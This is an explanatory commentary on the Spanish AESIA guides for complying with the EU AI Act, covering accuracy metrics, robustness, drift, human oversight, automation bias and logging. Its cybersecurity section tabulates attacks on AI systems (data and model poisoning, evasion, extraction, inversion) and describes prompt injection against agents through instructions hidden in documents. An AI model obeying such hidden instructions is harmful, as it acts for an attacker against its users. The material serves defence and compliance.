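A system trained on good data can still make serious mistakes, break down or be compromised by an attacker. Article 15 therefore requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the correct ones. Robustness is its ability to keep working properly when inputs are unusual or something fails. Cybersecurity is its ability to resist attempts to manipulate it or steal from it.

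The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but for now each provider chooses its own levels. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and Article 13 extends this to robustness and cybersecurity. A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft when the guides came out.

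The Spanish version of the AI Act translates "accuracy" as "precisión", but in machine learning "precision" means only the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. AESIA (2025) tries to clear this up in a note in Guide 9, but the note contradicts itself. It first translates "accuracy" as "precisión", then translates it as "exactitud" and uses "precisión" for both "precision" and "performance". On its English web page, AESIA calls Guides 9 and 10 "Precision" and "Solidity" instead of "Accuracy" and "Robustness". A provider can avoid misunderstandings by writing out the formula for every metric it declares.

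### Choosing an accuracy metric

AESIA advises providers to choose a metric based on the system's purpose and the harm its mistakes could cause. An annex lists options for each type of model. For example, a system that predicts a number needs a measure of the average error, and one that sorts cases into two groups needs a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong result. The provider should also compare its system with a simpler model and use a statistical test to check that any improvement is not due to chance.

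The promotion system ranks employees, so its provider chooses a metric for rankings, discounted cumulative gain (DCG). DCG divides each employee's score for how well they suit the post by log(k+1), where k is their place in the ranking, and adds up the results, so mistakes near the top affect the total most.

A human resources manager could easily misread a discounted cumulative gain (DCG) score. Suppose three employees deserve scores of 3, 2 and 1. With base-2 logarithms, ranking them in the right order gives a DCG of 4.76. The reverse order, which is the worst possible, gives 3.76, or 79% of the best score, and a random order averages 4.26. A provider that declares a DCG should also give these reference points, because without them almost any ranking will look good.

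### Why overall accuracy can mislead

The police tool from Guide 2 estimates whether a complaint is false. In this invented test, 50 of 1,000 complaints are false, and the provider compares two settings of the tool with a program that never flags anything.

| Setting | False, flagged | False, missed | Genuine, flagged | Genuine, accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
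| Never flags | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Cautious | 20 | 30 | 10 | 940 | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Sensitive | 40 | 10 | 76 | 874 | 91.4% | 86.0% |

The useless program is right 95% of the time because most complaints are genuine. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of false complaints that the tool flags and the share of genuine ones that it accepts. AESIA describes it as especially useful when the groups differ in size. But here balanced accuracy is higher for the sensitive setting, under which 76 of the 116 people flagged had told the truth.

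Neither metric reflects that one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the police decide that doubting a genuine victim does ten times as much harm as missing a false complaint. The total harm is then 50 units if the program never flags anything, 130 with the cautious setting and 770 with the sensitive one. The police would do better without the program, even though the cautious setting is the most accurate of the three. The program is worth using only if doubting a victim is less than twice as bad as missing a false complaint.

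In its version of this example, AESIA identifies the right danger, that the tool could treat a true complaint as false. But the metric it picks, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't show how often this happens. The curve plots the share of false complaints caught against the share of genuine ones flagged, across all possible settings. An area of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means no ability to tell the groups apart. If the cautious and sensitive settings belong to the same model, they have the same area, about 0.87 with these figures. In its own annex, AESIA prefers a different curve, based on precision, when the groups are very unequal in size. The example does add a confusion matrix to the documentation, and police forces would probably learn more from that than from the area under the curve.

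### Setting and declaring a level

AESIA doesn't suggest a minimum accuracy for any of its examples. It tells the provider to set one that suits the purpose, and to alert a person when the system may no longer meet it. The provider should decide how to weigh different kinds of mistakes before it sees the test results, just as it must with the thresholds that Article 9 requires.

The accuracy level means little if the model was trained on the test cases. In the police example, the provider therefore calculates a code, called a hash, from the text of each complaint and makes sure that no hash appears in more than one dataset. This finds only exact copies, because changing even one comma produces a different hash. One version of a complaint could still end up in the training data and another in the test data, so the provider should also search for near-copies, especially since officers may reuse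 standard phrases.

The example also uses only complaints in Castilian Spanish. Its results would be weak evidence of how the system handles complaints in Catalan, Basque or Galician, and the provider should declare that limit.

A useful declaration for the cautious setting could read: "In a test on 1,000 complaints in Castilian Spanish, the system flagged 20 of 50 false complaints and 10 of 950 genuine ones." The provider should add that, with this many cases, the true share of genuine complaints flagged could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.9%.

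AESIA recommends putting such details in a model card, which briefly describes the model's purpose, results and limitations and gives separate results for vulnerable groups. It warns that until these cards are standardised, their value depends on the honesty of whoever writes them. Deployers also have to understand the figures. In AESIA's promotion example, an employer adds a few hours of staff training on the accuracy metric.

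### Changed and faulty inputs

In Guide 10, AESIA (2025) links robustness closely to accuracy, describing a robust system as one that stays accurate on inputs that were not in its training data but fall within its intended use. AESIA divides robustness into several properties, including stability and sensitivity, which concern how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. For example, an insulin pump must keep its doses within the recommended limits despite small variations in its sensor readings. Another property, relevance, concerns whether the system relies on the right information.

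AESIA proposes a simple test for the police tool. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, uses a general Spanish word list to randomly change 5% of the words in each, and studies how this affects the results.

The idea is good, but inserting random words doesn't imitate real variation well. Replacing "not" in "he did not threaten me" could change the meaning, and the tool might then be right to change its answer. Officers are more likely to make typing errors, use regional expressions or summarise the same events differently. The provider could ask several officers to write up the same statement and compare the results. AESIA also doesn't set a pass mark. One option is to require that no more than 1% of genuine complaints switch to "false".

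AESIA's general method has six steps: set objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider returns to an earlier step and may add metrics or redesign the experiments. The provider could therefore keep changing the test until the system passes, so it should record every failed attempt and use new test data for the final decision.

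For some systems, mathematicians can prove that no input within a certain range will cause a particular error. AESIA explains these "formal methods" at length, but its police example does not use one. In that example, the provider builds a function from word frequencies that gives the right answer for a small control group, then compares the function's predictions with the AI system's. The function is a second, simpler model, so both could be wrong even if they agree.

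Faulty data need a different approach. In the promotion example, errors in other company systems leave some employees' records incomplete. The provider's system lists everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps. It also produces a second ranking that uses estimates for the missing data. The average is a bad cut-off because, if half the records lack performance reviews, it falls and the system may overlook serious gaps. A fixed list of essential fields would work better, and the system should not rank anyone until those fields are complete.

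### Backups and safe failure

When a system can no longer work reliably, AESIA wants it to alert the people responsible and to be able to shut itself down if nobody responds within a set time. AESIA bases part of this advice on "suffering-focused" AI safety, the idea that preventing the worst outcomes is easier than making sure everything always works. In practice, the provider should decide in advance which failure would do the least harm.

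Switching off is not safe for every system. A police tool can stop and leave all complaints to officers, but an insulin pump that stops could endanger the patient. It would be safer for the pump to return to a fixed dose programmed by a doctor and sound an alarm.

AESIA's police example has copies of the system in several data centres, so a failure at one site does not interrupt the service. Automated tests check the accuracy of each new version before it is installed. These measures protect against power cuts and faulty updates, but not against the model's own mistakes, which every copy will repeat. The police also need a way to process complaints without the tool, and should practise doing so.

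AESIA tells providers they must supply automatic backups and recovery tools. *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance With The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Valín, 2026) similarly states that redundancy mechanisms "should be in place". Article 15 is less strict and lists redundancy as one way to achieve robustness. A small company may choose another way if it can show that its system fails safely.

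### Drift

A system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. AESIA describes two ways in which this happens:

- **The inputs change.** The police tool might start to receive many more complaints about online fraud than it saw in training. In AESIA's notation, P(X) changes.
- **The right answer for the same input changes.** People who invent complaints might learn to copy details that used to be typical of genuine ones. P(Y|X) changes.

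AESIA lists a third type, in which the model is too simple to capture the patterns in its data. This problem exists from the first day, so it is not a decline over time.

The two kinds of drift need different checks. A provider can detect a change in inputs by comparing new complaints with the training data. To detect a change in the right answers, someone has to establish what the right answers are now. The dashboard that AESIA recommends for tracking the promotion system's accuracy also depends on knowing the right answers, and an employer may not know for a year whether it promoted the right person.

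AESIA mentions methods that estimate accuracy from the model's confidence when the right answers are unknown. These methods can give an early warning if only the inputs have changed. But if the right answers for the same inputs have changed, the model's confidence may stay the same, so people should also review a random sample of cases at regular intervals.

Retraining is the usual remedy, though AESIA warns that it is not always practical. It can also cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The provider should therefore test each new version on old cases as well as recent ones. AESIA also suggests releasing an update to a small group of users first.

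### Feedback loops

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. AESIA sensibly applies its advice to systems that developers retrain from time to time, as well as those that learn automatically. However, most of that advice concerns drift and forgetting, and AESIA does not show how biased outputs come to influence later inputs.

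The sensitive setting in the table above could easily start one. It flags 116 complaints, of which 76 are genuine. If officers close all of these without investigating them properly and record them as false, the next version will learn from 76 wrong labels. It will also appear more accurate, because the records will match its mistakes.

In AESIA's example, officers can correct the tool's errors, and those cases are added to future training data. This helps only if officers discover the errors, and they are least likely to find them in complaints they have stopped investigating. The police could investigate a random sample of flagged complaints as if the tool had not flagged them. The provider should also exclude from the training data any outcomes that the tool influenced, and keep a test set whose labels come from independent investigations.

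### Building a threat model

Guide 11 covers deliberate attacks and assumes that the company also has ordinary IT security. AESIA (2025) starts by listing the assets that need protection, such as data, models, software and documents, and the people who work with them, including what each person may do. The provider then identifies each asset's weaknesses, chooses controls and names who is responsible. The result is a threat model, which the provider should link to its risk management and update as new attacks appear.

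In the social aid example, a start-up records all this in an ordinary spreadsheet. The assets listed include ten years of anonymised aid decisions, and the people listed range from data scientists to sales staff. The format suits a small company, but the example includes only the provider's own staff. A threat model should also cover who might attack the system and why. An applicant might want money, an intermediary might want to sell successful applications, and a criminal might want information about people in financial difficulty.

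AESIA describes these attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Examples of AESIA's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the data that the model learns from | Version control, checks for unusual cases and wrong labels |
| Model poisoning | Alter the model itself, for instance during an update | Access limits, version control |
| Evasion | Submit an input designed to produce a wrong result | Input checks, training on known attacks |
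| Inversion | Learn about the people in the training data | Differential privacy |
| Extraction | Copy the model by studying its answers | Query limits, less detailed outputs |
| Supply chain | Compromise software or hardware from another company | Component inventory, vulnerability scans |
| Side channel | Learn about the system from its power use or response times | No entry in AESIA's tables of controls |
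| Denial of service | Overload the system | No entry in AESIA's tables of controls |

In the aid example, a "red team" attacks every new version from the development team, or "blue team". Automated tests repeat known attacks, so even a small firm can run them often. The system also rejects applications with values outside the expected range. This check would not catch a false but plausible income, so the authority still needs to compare applicants' figures with tax records.

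AESIA recognises that anonymised data can still carry risks, because an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. It recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. But its example describes this as adding noise to the data, without setting a limit on that effect. Noise alone does not guarantee privacy, and the provider should state how strong the protection is and how much it reduces accuracy.

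Some of the technical advice is out of date. AESIA recommends "defensive distillation", which trains a second model on the first one's outputs so that the second is harder to fool. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that attackers could get around it. AESIA warns that its list is incomplete and refers readers to regularly updated sources, which providers should check before picking a defence from the tables.

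### An inventory of model defects

Attackers can also exploit defects that the system had from the start. AESIA distinguishes defects in the model itself from those that arise when a company connects it to other software. The provider should research the known weaknesses of its type of model, add them to the threat model and document a control for each.

For the attendance system, one listed risk is that a pattern on an employee's shirt could make the camera miss them or mistake them for a colleague. The provider in AESIA's example uses specialised detection methods and regular attack tests, and a dashboard shows unusual results by department. The employer could also let employees see and correct their recorded hours, which is a simpler safeguard.

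Another common defect is a difference between the test environment and the real one. The aid system has to run on the computers of many regional and local authorities, which may have different software versions. To make it run the same way on all of them, its provider delivers it in containers, which are packages that include the software it needs.

AESIA tells providers to list each of the system's vulnerabilities, along with its control, in the user manual. It also says that too much public information about a model is a vulnerability. A provider can follow both pieces of guidance by telling ordinary users what to watch for and giving technical details only to the administrators who need them.

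### What the provider and the deployer each do

Article 15 is mainly the provider's responsibility, but the deployer may control the computers, accounts and data that an attacker would target. AESIA divides the work according to how the provider delivers the system:

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs it as an online service | Carries out the security measures throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions and manages its own staff's roles |
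| The deployer runs it on its own computers or cloud account | Supplies secure installation steps, instructions and updates | Protects the installed system and controls access to it |
| The deployer completes the training | Explains how to apply the data controls | Also takes on the provider's security measures for the training data |

The last arrangement doesn't automatically make the deployer the provider under the Act. That depends, for example, on whether the deployer has substantially modified the system.

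Under all three guides, the deployer is supposed to understand the system's metrics and report problems. AESIA also suggests that deployers study the statistical significance of differences between models. A large bank may have people who can do that, but a small town council probably doesn't. The council needs a few clear warning signs and a contact at the provider who will respond.

### General-purpose models and agents

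The four main example systems in Guides 9 to 11 each do one fixed task. Many newer products instead build on a general-purpose model. The Airbus assistant in the sandbox, for example, builds on Gemini. The guides' basic approach is to start with the purpose, identify the harmful mistakes, test for them and list the threats. This approach still works for products built on a general-purpose model, but many of the guides' specific metrics and controls do not.

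For language models, AESIA suggests metrics such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with a reference. Neither measures whether an answer is safe to follow. If the assistant gives a torque of 400 newton metres for a bolt instead of the 40 in the manual, its wording is still almost identical to the manual's. AESIA's list of suggested comparison models ends with GPT-3, from 2020, and "etc." Beating GPT-3 would prove very little today, though AESIA tells providers to update their benchmarks.

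A provider could instead ask engineers to write 500 realistic questions and check the assistant's answers, counting dangerous errors separately from harmless ones. If it finds no dangerous errors, it can be about 95% confident that their true rate on similar questions is below 0.6%. The questions should be new and private, because AESIA's method for keeping training and test data separate requires access to both, and a company that rents a model rarely has the training data.

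Accuracy can also fall when the supplier changes a rented model, so the provider should use a fixed version where possible and repeat its tests before switching to another.

#### Systems that act

AESIA's concept of "reachability" is useful for agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. Reachability is whether a system can reach the states it should and avoid those it should not. None of the worked examples applies it. The promotion system's provider selects only the other four robustness properties, which makes sense for a system that just produces a ranking.

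Testing whole tasks is important because small error rates add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. If the social aid system became an agent that could also make payments, its provider should define forbidden outcomes, such as paying someone before an official approves the decision. The provider could then run the agent many times in a copy of the real environment and count how often those outcomes occur.

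Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Range checks can validate the numbers on an aid form, but they cannot detect instructions hidden in an attached letter. None of AESIA's four tables of vulnerabilities includes this attack. AESIA refers readers to a list of risks for language models by OWASP, a software security organisation, and the threat model for these products should include that list from the start.

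One of AESIA's general principles is to give people only the access their role requires. This is a good defence here, and a provider can apply it to agents too. An agent that reads applications, for example, does not need permission to change bank details. The provider should list the agent in the inventory alongside the staff, with its own account and limits, and require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

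Other advice is hard to follow with a rented model. AESIA recommends avoiding well-known models where possible, because attackers can practise on them, and Valín (2026) repeats this in the next part of the series. A company building on a popular general-purpose model cannot do that, and an obscure model may have had less security testing. AESIA also says elsewhere in the guide that a system should remain secure even if attackers know the model.

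The division of work between provider and deployer also leaves out the model's supplier. AESIA suggests contracts that require outside developers to undergo audits, fix serious vulnerabilities by a deadline and have an incident plan. A ten-person company has little chance of getting Google to accept its audit terms. But Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that a high-risk provider needs from its suppliers. If the supplier offers too little for the provider to show that its own product complies, the provider should choose another model or keep the product off the market.

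## Human oversight and instructions for users (Guides 6 and 8)

Many of the safeguards for accuracy and security depend on a person noticing that the system is wrong. Guide 6 explains how to make this human oversight possible, as Article 14 requires. Guide 8 covers the information that deployers must be given under Article 13. Both use the social aid system and the insulin pump as examples.

### What Article 14 requires

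The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, change or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

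How extensive the oversight measures must be depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Guide 6 sets out only Article 14, so a deployer that reads only that guide could miss this requirement.

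### Guide 6's five measures

AESIA (2025) proposes five measures and divides the work as follows:

| Measure | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | Builds the technical functions | States its requirements, tests the system before accepting it and checks it in use |
| Human-machine interface | Supplies it | Uses it to monitor the system |
| Governance model | Has its own and supplies guidelines | Adapts the guidelines to its staff and procedures, and trains people |
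| Forced error mode | Builds a mode that produces deliberate mistakes | Uses it to test and train staff |
| Level of autonomy | Builds the necessary controls | Chooses the level and the procedure |

This division suits software that a deployer commissions. At the end of the guide, AESIA lists eight requirements documents for the deployer to write, on subjects from risk management to cybersecurity. A town council that buys a finished product is unlikely to write any of them, and the provider must meet the Act's requirements whether or not a customer asks it to.

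The last row of the table is also doubtful. Article 14 requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, so the deployer can't choose them freely. If the instructions require officials to approve every decision, a council that switched to occasional checks would probably breach its duty to follow them.

AESIA distinguishes three levels of oversight. "Human in command", which always applies, means that people keep ultimate responsibility and decide whether to use the system. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the result. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, because some harm is hard to undo.

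That recommendation doesn't fit the insulin pump. In Guide 6, a doctor approves or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it, but in Guide 2 the pump delivers insulin automatically. If the pump adjusted the dose every five minutes, the doctor would have to approve 288 doses a day for each patient, including at night. More realistically, the doctor could set limits in advance, and the patient could switch the pump to its fixed backup dose.

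The English version adds to the confusion by referring to a dose "prescribed by the patient and validated by the doctor", whereas in AESIA's Spanish text (2025) the system proposes the dose.

### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

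AESIA tells companies to write this check into their governance model, but its definitions could lead some of them to skip it. It describes identification as searching a whole population and "recognition" as searching a limited group, such as the people allowed into a building, and then notes that the Act refers to identification. However, the Act's definition sets no minimum database size. Under AESIA's distinction, the rule would not cover the attendance system from Guide 2 because it searches only a staff list, yet Guide 2 classifies that system as remote biometric identification. Its provider should assume that the rule applies.

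The rule could make such a system pointless. One that records 200 employees arriving and leaving produces 400 matches a day, which need 800 checks. At ten seconds each, that is more than two hours of work a day. Employers might argue that they act on a match only when they cut someone's pay, but the Act does not settle this.

The guide doesn't explain how to keep the two checks separate either. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second person sees the first one's answer and copies it, the rate stays at one in ten. The software should therefore hide the first answer until the second person has decided.

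### From the system's result to the official's decision

In this invented case, a mother with two children applies for social aid. The steps follow Guides 6 and 8.

1. **The system produces a result.** It predicts that the family is at risk of social exclusion and proposes €300 to €400 a month.
2. **An official opens the case.** The screen shows the general criteria, such as income, family size, regular expenses and disability. It also shows the results for similar families and the reasons for this one. A note explains that the range would rise to between €500 and €600 if the application included a grandmother who needs care and who appears in other records.
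3. **The official checks the evidence.** The payslips match the income on the screen. The official asks the mother whether the grandmother lives with the family, and she sends proof.
4. **The official decides.** The official marks the range as wrong and enters €550. The system records both the proposal and the decision.
5. **The family gets an explanation.** It describes in plain language why the family will receive this amount.

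The official needs access to the original documents and the authority to go outside the proposed range without asking a manager. They must also be able to delay the decision while waiting for an answer. In one example in Guide 8 (AESIA, 2025), managers notice that a family's amount is out of line with past awards and send the provider a request. The request may improve the system, but the example includes no step to correct the family's award in the meantime. In the matching pump example, the doctor also deals with the dose straight away.

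Oversight could become a formality at several points, most seriously when a family is refused. Guide 6 describes an official who validates the amount, but a refused family has no amount to validate. Unless the procedure also sends refusals to an official, the cases in which a mistake does the most harm might go unreviewed.

Comparing a decision with those for similar families can also give false reassurance. AESIA repeatedly recommends checking that decisions are consistent, but a system that undervalues care for grandparents will make the same error for every similar family, so its wrong decisions will look consistent.

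Workload also affects human oversight. An official with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If accepting the system's proposal takes one click but changing it requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, the official can't change many.

### What experiments have found

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased AI recommendations affect hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington (2025). Participants with no AI or a neutral one picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reports that moderately biased advice shifted participants' choices in the direction of the bias. Participants given severely biased advice made decisions only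 slightly less biased than the recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

Expertise and training do not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group was offered the original suggestions, while the other was offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the second group's other three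 cases had no planted errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure. Some studies found that people under time pressure relied more on automation, while others found that they relied on it less.

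People do not always defer, however. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks suited to their work, and the other studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of the bias. Caseworkers who know their field may therefore do better than the hiring experiment suggests, although the trained physicians still made more mistakes.

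An EU experiment found the opposite problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between 12 pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from a "fair" AI or a "generic" one, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. Participants often overrode both AIs. Even so, the generic AI turned a slight preference for women into discrimination against them, and participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

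### How well Guide 6 responds to these findings

To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends the forced error mode, and training followed by an evaluation. The physicians' results suggest that training is not enough, though it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Warnings are not enough either. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it.

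The forced error mode is the best of the five measures because it tests what people do. In the aid example, the system proposes a range that doesn't fit the family's income, and the official has to notice, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA doesn't suggest how many errors to include. An official who catches 70% of errors has a 17% chance of catching all of them in a test with five, but less than a 0.1% chance in a test with 20.

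The errors should also come after a long run of correct results, when people have started to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions. When later suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

AESIA's examples involve errors that a careful person can find in a single file. But in the hiring experiment, all the candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was obviously wrong, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. Deployers should therefore include a biased batch of cases in the test and show overseers the results by group. The statistical dashboards that AESIA proposes in Guide 8 could show these breakdowns in daily use.

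AESIA limits forced errors to test environments, since a deliberate mistake in real use could harm someone. This is sensible, but people may be more careful when they know it is a test. An authority could also ask officials to decide a random 5% of real applications before they see the system's proposal, then compare these decisions with the rest. This would not require showing anyone a false result, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

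Guide 6 barely addresses two other findings. It does not advise providers to make rejecting a result as easy as accepting it, though this would take little effort. It also gives no rules for when to override the system, although the professionals in the EU experiment asked for them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidelines, along with continuous monitoring of the results. Monitoring should cover overrides too, because an official who overrides the system can add bias as well as remove it.

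### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain. The examples in the table are invented.

| Required content | Example for the social aid system |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | A support address and telephone number |
| Purpose, capabilities and limits, including accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | "In tests, the system refused 10% of entitled majority applicants and 25% of entitled minority applicants." |
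| Changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | A yearly update of the income limits |
| Human oversight measures | "An official must review every grant and every refusal." |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Five years of support, with monthly updates |
| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Steps for exporting the record of a decision |

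AESIA recommends publishing the instructions on a website, wiki or document page and suggests an outline for them. The outline covers contact details, purpose, unsuitable uses, accuracy, possible biases and attacks, data, logs and updates. It leaves out human oversight measures and computing resources, both of which Article 13 requires. Providers should work from the list in the Act and use the outline only to organise the instructions. They should also keep dated copies, because a wiki can change after an official has relied on it.

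### How explanations are meant to help

AESIA wants the system to provide explanations at three levels: its general criteria, its results for a group of similar cases, and each individual decision. The system should adapt the language to the reader, so a technician and a family would get different versions.

For individual decisions, AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which describe what would have led to a different result. Suppose the aid system requires at least 60 points and a family has 55. Including a dependent relative would add 15 points, and earning €100 less a month would add 5. Either change would qualify the family for aid. From the first, the family learns which document to send. The second is useless and might encourage someone to lie about their income, so the provider has to choose which counterfactuals to show.

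An explanation also has to protect privacy. In AESIA's example, a family learns that it would have received aid if it had declared a dependent person whom the system had detected. That message could reveal a relative's disability to whoever filled in the form. AESIA warns elsewhere in the guide against disclosing private information, but does not connect the warning to this example.

AESIA also recommends using the simplest model that does the job. For both example systems, it chooses decision trees and linear regressions, which people can follow, and rules out neural networks. It argues that extra accuracy "might not be relevant" for social aid, but gives no separate reason for the pump. The pump's manufacturer should compare the models before choosing one, because a model that is easy to follow can still give a dangerous dose.

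If a provider uses a complex model, AESIA suggests explaining its results with a simpler model built to imitate it. AESIA acknowledges that this does not make the system fully transparent. If the two models agree on 95% of applications, the explanation will be wrong for at least some of the other 5%, which may well come from the unusual families that most need a careful review.

Explanations can also fail to improve decisions. The participants in the EU experiment saw how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. For the aid system, a link from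 "low income" to the payslip would probably help an official more than a well-written paragraph.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer, whereas Article 50 mainly covers what the public needs to know. Article 50 also applies to systems that are not high-risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

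If the aid authority's website has a chatbot that helps families to apply, the chatbot must tell them that it is AI. This duty does not apply to the scoring system behind it, which does not talk to families, but the system's provider must still give the authority instructions under Article 13. A family refused aid has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86. If the family asks, the authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

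The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), but those in Article 13 will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Some systems will then have to meet both sets of duties. Hogan Lovells give the example of emotion recognition, which is high-risk and must also be disclosed by deployers to the people exposed to it.

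## Logs, monitoring, incident reports and technical documentation (Guides 12 to 15)

When a high-risk system makes a mistake, the provider has to find out why and whether it could happen again. Guides 12 to 15 cover the evidence this requires: logs, a monitoring system, incident reports and a technical file. AESIA uses different examples in each guide, so this section follows one invented case through all four.

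A manufacturer installs version 3.2 of its software on some of its insulin pumps. At 3.10 a.m. the next day, one pump gives a patient 5 units of insulin, although the usual dose at her blood sugar level is 0.5. She loses consciousness, spends two days in hospital and recovers.

### What the pump should log

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

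In Guide 12, AESIA (2025) tells companies to start with the measures in their risk management system. For each measure, they decide whether they need a log as evidence. If they do, they define its purpose, scope and fields, and name the people responsible for it.

The table shows an invented log of the wrong dose and compares it with the fields that AESIA suggests for the pump.

| Field | Entry | In AESIA's pump example? |
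|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:10 | Yes |
| Blood sugar before the dose | 120 mg/dL | Yes |
| Dose the model calculated | 5 units | No |
| Insulin delivered | 5 units | Yes |
| Blood sugar afterwards | 42 mg/dL | Yes |
| Alert | Low blood sugar, 04:25 | Yes |
| Software version | 3.2, installed the day before | No |

The pump example omits the two fields investigators need most, the calculated dose and the software version. Without the calculated dose, they can't tell whether the model set the dose too high or the pump's mechanism delivered too much. They also might not connect the fault with the update if they don't know the software version. AESIA's general list of log contents includes the model's version and settings, but a manufacturer that copied the pump example would leave them out.

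AESIA also suggests logging interactions with other medicines and changes in the patient's diet. A pump can't detect these, so someone has to enter them. The manufacturer should mark these entries as manual, because a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification. The logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. AESIA's attendance example includes all four, along with the system's confidence in the match and details of the camera.

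### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

AESIA recommends storing logs on more than one server, limiting access, and recording who opened them, when and from where. People can work with a copy to protect the original.

For the promotion system, AESIA lists nine responsibilities, from designing the logs to deleting them, and suggests that someone outside the development team could capture the logs. For the pump, however, it suggests making the developers responsible for the logs' accuracy and integrity. This is a poor choice, because the logs may contain evidence of the developers' own mistakes. A small manufacturer could automatically send a daily copy of the logs to someone outside the team.

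Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. AESIA doesn't discuss who controls the logs on a device that a patient takes home. The manufacturer and the hospital should settle this in their contract, and after an incident the hospital should download the logs before anyone resets the device.

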